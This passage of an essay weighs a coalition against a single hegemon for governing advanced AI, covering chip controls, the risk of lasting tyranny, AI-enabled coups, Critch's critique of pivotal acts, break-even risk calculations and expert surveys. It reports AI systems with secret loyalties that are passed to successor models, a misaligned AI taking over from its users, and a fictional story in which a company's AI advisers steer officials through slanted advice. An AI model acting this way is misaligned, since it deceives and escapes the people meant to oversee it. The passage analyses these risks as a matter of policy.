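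No procedure can make the United States or China obey. If one of them broke the agreement, the other could leave it or resort to the kind of sabotage MAIM describes. Hendrycks and Khoja see deterrence as the path to an agreement because a state is unlikely to accept limits if it cannot stop a cheater. A coalition of rivals would then need to back its agreement with some of MAIM's threats and detect violations in time to respond.

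Smuggling weakens controls on AI chips. The Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests more inspectors, cameras that show whether chips are still in place, and chips that work out which country they are in by timing signals from known locations. *5 Plan A scenarios* warns that someone with physical access to a chip might disable such controls, and that governments would still have to collect or guard existing chips. A leak of a few thousand chips matters little as long as training a leading model takes far more.

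A coalition's limits on training will become harder to enforce as training becomes more efficient. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today, and better methods halve the number every year. After five years it would take about 3,000, and after ten years about 100, which would fit in a small office. The coalition would have to keep lowering its limits and inspecting more places, or use the years it had gained to build defenses that work no matter who has the model.

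Chip controls are least effective against models that developers have already published. Training GLM-5.3 took a large cluster, but running a copy takes only a few chips. A coalition could monitor large cloud companies and ask them to report suspicious customers. But either a coalition or a hegemon would have to search computers all over the world to find every private copy.

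## What a hegemon would put at risk

An agency that could search the world's computers for dangerous AI models could also search them for its critics' plans. The arguments for a hegemon show that a world with no common enforcer may be very dangerous, but not that a dominant power would be safer. A dominant power could fail too, and some of its failures would be very hard to undo.

### Tyranny that nobody can reverse

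Bostrom lists many of the drawbacks himself. Better tools of social control could help a despotic government survive a rebellion. Constant surveillance could let an intolerant majority force its beliefs on everyone, and people who think their every remark is recorded may stop saying anything unusual. A world government would also be a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology or interest group captured it, that could be "game over for political progress," because the regime might never let anyone try an alternative that might work better.

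Past dictatorships have eventually ended, but a global one might last much longer. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, published by the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, summarizes the economist Bryan Caplan's reasons. If one totalitarian government ruled the world, its subjects would have no freer country to compare with their own. Technology could improve surveillance and perhaps lengthen leaders' lives, delaying the succession struggles that often weaken such regimes. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* adds that people could not escape by moving somewhere better.

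These arguments apply most strongly to a singleton. A hegemon in the narrow sense lets other countries run most of their own affairs, so people could still compare governments and perhaps move.

Supporters would also limit the hegemon's powers in a constitution. Bostrom's argument requires only that the hegemon be able to stop acts that nearly everyone condemns and settle disputes that could otherwise devastate civilization. It would not need to make states cooperate on anything else. It might also do much good, for instance by ending wars and reducing military spending. *Singleton*, an online essay, also predicts that a single world government would reduce most of the largest risks, but it counts a stable tyranny with mass surveillance as an existential risk itself.

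A narrow mandate would help, but somebody has to be able to enforce it against the hegemon. A president who ignores a court may face opposition from legislators and regional governments, and officers may refuse orders. But only states about as strong as the hegemon could remove it for breaking its rules, and states that strong could also refuse its inspections. The mandate could also expand, because preventing mass destruction might come to mean supervising biology, chip factories and AI research, which together make up a large part of a modern economy.

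Shared control of the surveillance system would protect people better than a written promise, but it would also make the arrangement more like a coalition.

### A small group with loyal AI

In the past, anyone who wanted to seize a government needed many helpers, such as soldiers and officials, who could refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that AI could remove this safeguard by doing the helpers' work.

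A small group could use AI to seize power in several ways. A head of state could demand military AI that obeys them instead of the law. Developers could build a secret loyalty into a system that behaves normally until the plotters need it. And if only a few people in a company or government can use the most capable AI, they could have it plan a takeover, hack other forces or design weapons while everyone else has only much weaker systems.

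80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* explains how AI systems with a secret loyalty could pass it on to the successors they help build, until an army bought a system that had it. Mature democracies almost never have coups, but elsewhere a few battalions have sometimes taken over a country by persuading other forces to stay out of the way.

A coup like this is a form of AI misuse, so better alignment would not prevent it.

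80,000 Hours also tells a fictional story about something close to a hegemon. In 2029 a company called Apex AI automates AI research. The American government, afraid of China, puts all American AI development under a council of officials and executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers. When the president proposes blocking a merger that Apex wants, the council's models predict economic collapse, and the proposal fails. By 2035 the American economy has tripled while other countries have stagnated, and the council's decisions shape world markets. Without a coup, executives from Apex and its merger partner steer those decisions through slanted advice.

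The story shows how fear of a rival could make each step look reasonable, though it is not evidence that this will happen. It also shows why a hegemon would be an attractive target. Today, plotters who seized even the most powerful government would still have to deal with all the others. If that government already inspected and overruled the others, the plotters would have much less left to do.

Supporters of a hegemon can answer that a multipolar world has more governments to seize, and that rivalry gives each government a reason to rush untested AI into its army. A hegemon could also adopt the safeguards that Davidson and his co-authors recommend, such as training AI to refuse to help with coups, auditing it for hidden loyalties, and giving several official bodies access to the same capabilities. 80,000 Hours points out that most powerful people should want such safeguards, because they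 could lose everything to a rival who seized power.

The safeguards are worth having under any arrangement. But if they fail in a multipolar world, the plotters take over only one country, and other countries can still resist them.

### A hegemon whose AI is misaligned

People who use AI to seize power also take a risk. According to a comment under *AI-enabled coups*, they have to trust the AI because they can't easily use other people to keep it under control. If the AI has aims of its own, the people who used it may have made it easy for it to take over. A hegemon that came to power lawfully would have a similar problem if it relied on one AI to police the world.

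Vitalik Buterin sees hegemony as a source of danger. If everyone relies on one dominant AI and it proves misaligned, nobody has countermeasures left. He expects political pressure to tie such an AI closely to the military, which would make many alignment methods less effective. Even if the AI behaved well at first, he sees no clear way for people to stop depending on its continued alignment.

One argument for a hegemon is that fewer projects mean fewer chances of failure, and a project without rivals can take its time. Whether this makes the world safer depends on whether well-behaved AIs can contain one that misbehaves.

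Suppose each project has an independent 10 percent chance of producing a misaligned superintelligence. With one project, the risk is 10 percent. With five, the chance that at least one produces a misaligned superintelligence is about 41 percent, but the chance that all five do is 0.001 percent. Five projects are therefore much more dangerous than one if a single misaligned AI can defeat everybody, but much safer if one aligned AI is enough to stop the others.

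Real projects are less independent than this, as Demski's objection to Buterin implies, so five would offer less protection than calculated. A hegemon could run several different AIs and have them check one another, but the same authority would choose them all and could switch off the checks.

### The dangers of getting there

A hegemon has to become dominant before it can enforce anything, and the attempt may cause a disaster. The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch examined one version of this problem in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), which criticizes the idea that the first company to build safe AGI should carry out a pivotal act by force, for example by hacking competitors or destroying their chips.

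Critch argues that merely planning this would do harm. The company would have to hire people willing to attack others' property. These employees would probably make bad partners for other organizations, and as their numbers grew, they might stop trusting one another. Some would leave for competitors and take their knowledge of the plan with them. The competitors would then have reason to fear for their own safety, race harder and take more risks. If the company did gain a decisive technology, its staff would feel pressure to use it quickly, before anyone could stop them.

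The argument applies at least as well to states, which have armies. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect China to attack an American project that aimed at monopoly. Brandt and Segal, in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, report a 2026 survey of foreign policy experts, who thought the risks of military AI made war between great powers more likely. Just over half of them also thought a conflict between the United States and China would concentrate advanced AI in fewer hands. War could therefore help create a hegemon, but it would do terrible harm.

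Critch accepts that humanity should be able to shut down runaway AI in an emergency, perhaps with electromagnetic pulse devices that disable electronics, but objects to AI companies planning to do it themselves. Long before it has AGI, a company could persuade outsiders to support regulation by showing them what its systems can do. In a second essay, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch proposes that many states and companies each build part of a protective system that includes a more secure internet and pulse devices in many countries.

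In reply to the second essay, Yudkowsky argues that such a system would also need a frightening world enforcer. He asks who would control the devices, how they would monitor every computer, and what would happen to countries that refused to take part. In his view, the proposal sounds milder than destroying the world's AI chips only because it is vague. A commenter on the first essay adds that people who favor a pivotal act have usually considered governments but doubt that anyone can persuade them to act.

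Yudkowsky is right that the power to disable any computer would be dangerous no matter who built it. Spreading the work among many countries leaves that danger in place but reduces the fear that one of them is preparing to dominate the rest. That fear drives the race Critch describes.

Supporters of a hegemon might also hope for a peaceful rise, in which one country's economy outgrows the others. This would avoid the sabotage that Critch objects to, but rivals would see it happening and might attack while they still could.

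### A break-even comparison

A calculation shows how large these dangers can be before a hegemon becomes the worse choice. Let m be the annual chance of a catastrophe in a multipolar world. If m stays the same, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 100 years is 1 − (1 − m)^100, which is about 10 percent when m is 0.1 percent and about 63 percent when m is 1 percent.

Now suppose that a hegemon has a 20 percent chance in total of ending in disaster. This invented figure covers tyranny, a coup, misaligned AI and war on the way to dominance. The two worlds are equally dangerous over a century when

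1 − (1 − m)^100 = 0.2,

which gives m = 1 − 0.8^(1/100), or about 0.22 percent. If the yearly risk in the multipolar world is higher than that, the hegemon is safer. If it is lower, the multipolar world is safer.

The result depends heavily on how far ahead people look. War and seizures of power may well come early in a hegemon's history, while the risk in a multipolar world keeps accumulating. The table assumes that all of the hegemon's risk falls within the first 20 years.

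| Hegemon's total chance of disaster | Break-even yearly risk over 20 years | Break-even yearly risk over 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.26% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 0.53% | 0.11% |
| 20% | 1.1% | 0.22% |
| 50% | 3.4% | 0.69% |

Someone who cares mainly about the next two decades should therefore accept the 20 percent gamble only if the yearly risk in a multipolar world is above 1.1 percent, while someone who looks a century ahead might accept it at a fifth of that risk.

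The comparison treats all disasters as equally bad, which they may not be. The survivors of a pandemic that killed 15 percent of the world's people could rebuild, while a permanent tyranny would never end. If the hegemon's disasters were twice as bad on average, the break-even point over a century would rise from 0.22 to about 0.51 percent. If they were half as bad, perhaps because most tyrannies would eventually fall, it would drop to about 0.11 percent.

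The yearly risk probably won't stay constant either. If it starts at 1 percent and shrinks by a twentieth of its value every year as defenses improve, the total over a century is about 18 percent instead of 63 percent, slightly below the hegemon's 20 percent. But if it starts at 0.1 percent and grows by 3 percent of its value every year as dangerous technology spreads, the total is about 46 percent instead of 10 percent. The case for a hegemon may therefore depend more on whether the risk is rising or falling than on its present size.

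A hegemon also would not prevent all misuse. If it removed 90 percent of the yearly risk and still had its own 20 percent chance of disaster, the break-even point would rise only slightly, to 0.25 percent. If it removed just half, the break-even point would be about 0.44 percent, so a hegemon that is bad at finding hidden laboratories is much harder to justify. The calculation leaves out an enforcing coalition, which might prevent nearly as much misuse with less risk of tyranny.

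### What experts have estimated

No published survey seems to cover how experts compare the risks of a hegemon with those of a multipolar world, though several cover parts of the problem.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 10 percent if AI progresses rapidly and 2 percent if it progresses slowly. A catastrophe here means one that kills more than 10 percent of the world's people within five years. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the 10 percent forecast comes to about 0.14 percent a year, or 13 percent over a full century. If that were the risk in a multipolar world, and a hegemon could remove all of it, the hegemon's own chance of disaster over the century would have to be below 13 percent to lower the overall risk.

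These forecasts can't really be used as estimates of m, though, because they cover AI that acts against its operators as well as misuse, and they don't specify how many powers there are. Some forecasters may even have been thinking of a hegemon's failures. The definition also leaves out a tyranny that doesn't kill on that scale.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 on the chance that each of 24 risks would cause a catastrophe by 2030. On average, the experts who rated each risk put the chance at 21 percent for weapons and cyberattacks, 18 percent for the centralization of power, and 17 percent for competitive races. They put the chances at 12, 11 and 7 percent if governments and companies made practical, affordable efforts to reduce the risks.

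Saeri and colleagues defined catastrophe loosely, so that either $100 billion in losses or more than a million deaths would qualify. A 21 percent chance every five years would make such a catastrophe almost certain within a century, so the figure is little help in judging the risk that civilization ends. The category for centralized power also includes unfair distribution of wealth. Still, the experts considered concentrated power about as dangerous as weapons and cyberattacks, so there is good reason not to treat it as a minor side effect of preventing misuse.

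The best-known estimate of the risk of permanent tyranny comes from Caplan (Econlib, 2008), who gave a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He warned that people who turn to world government for protection against global catastrophes could help bring one about. 80,000 Hours thinks the risk is much lower than 5 percent.

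Caplan's 5 percent figure combines the chance that a world government arises with the chance that it becomes a lasting tyranny. Suppose such a tyranny could arise only through a hegemon. If the chance of a hegemon in that time were one in four, a hegemon would have a 20 percent chance of ending in lasting tyranny. If a hegemon were certain to arise, that chance would be only 5 percent. Caplan calls his estimate a guess, so neither number deserves much confidence.

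The risk from a hegemon also depends on which country it is. The United States and China are the only plausible candidates now, and China is already authoritarian. A democracy that became dominant might not stay democratic. Eight of the world's ten largest economies are democracies, including the United States. In the Forecasting Research Institute survey, the median expert gave a roughly 25 percent chance that at least two of the eight will have become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progresses rapidly.
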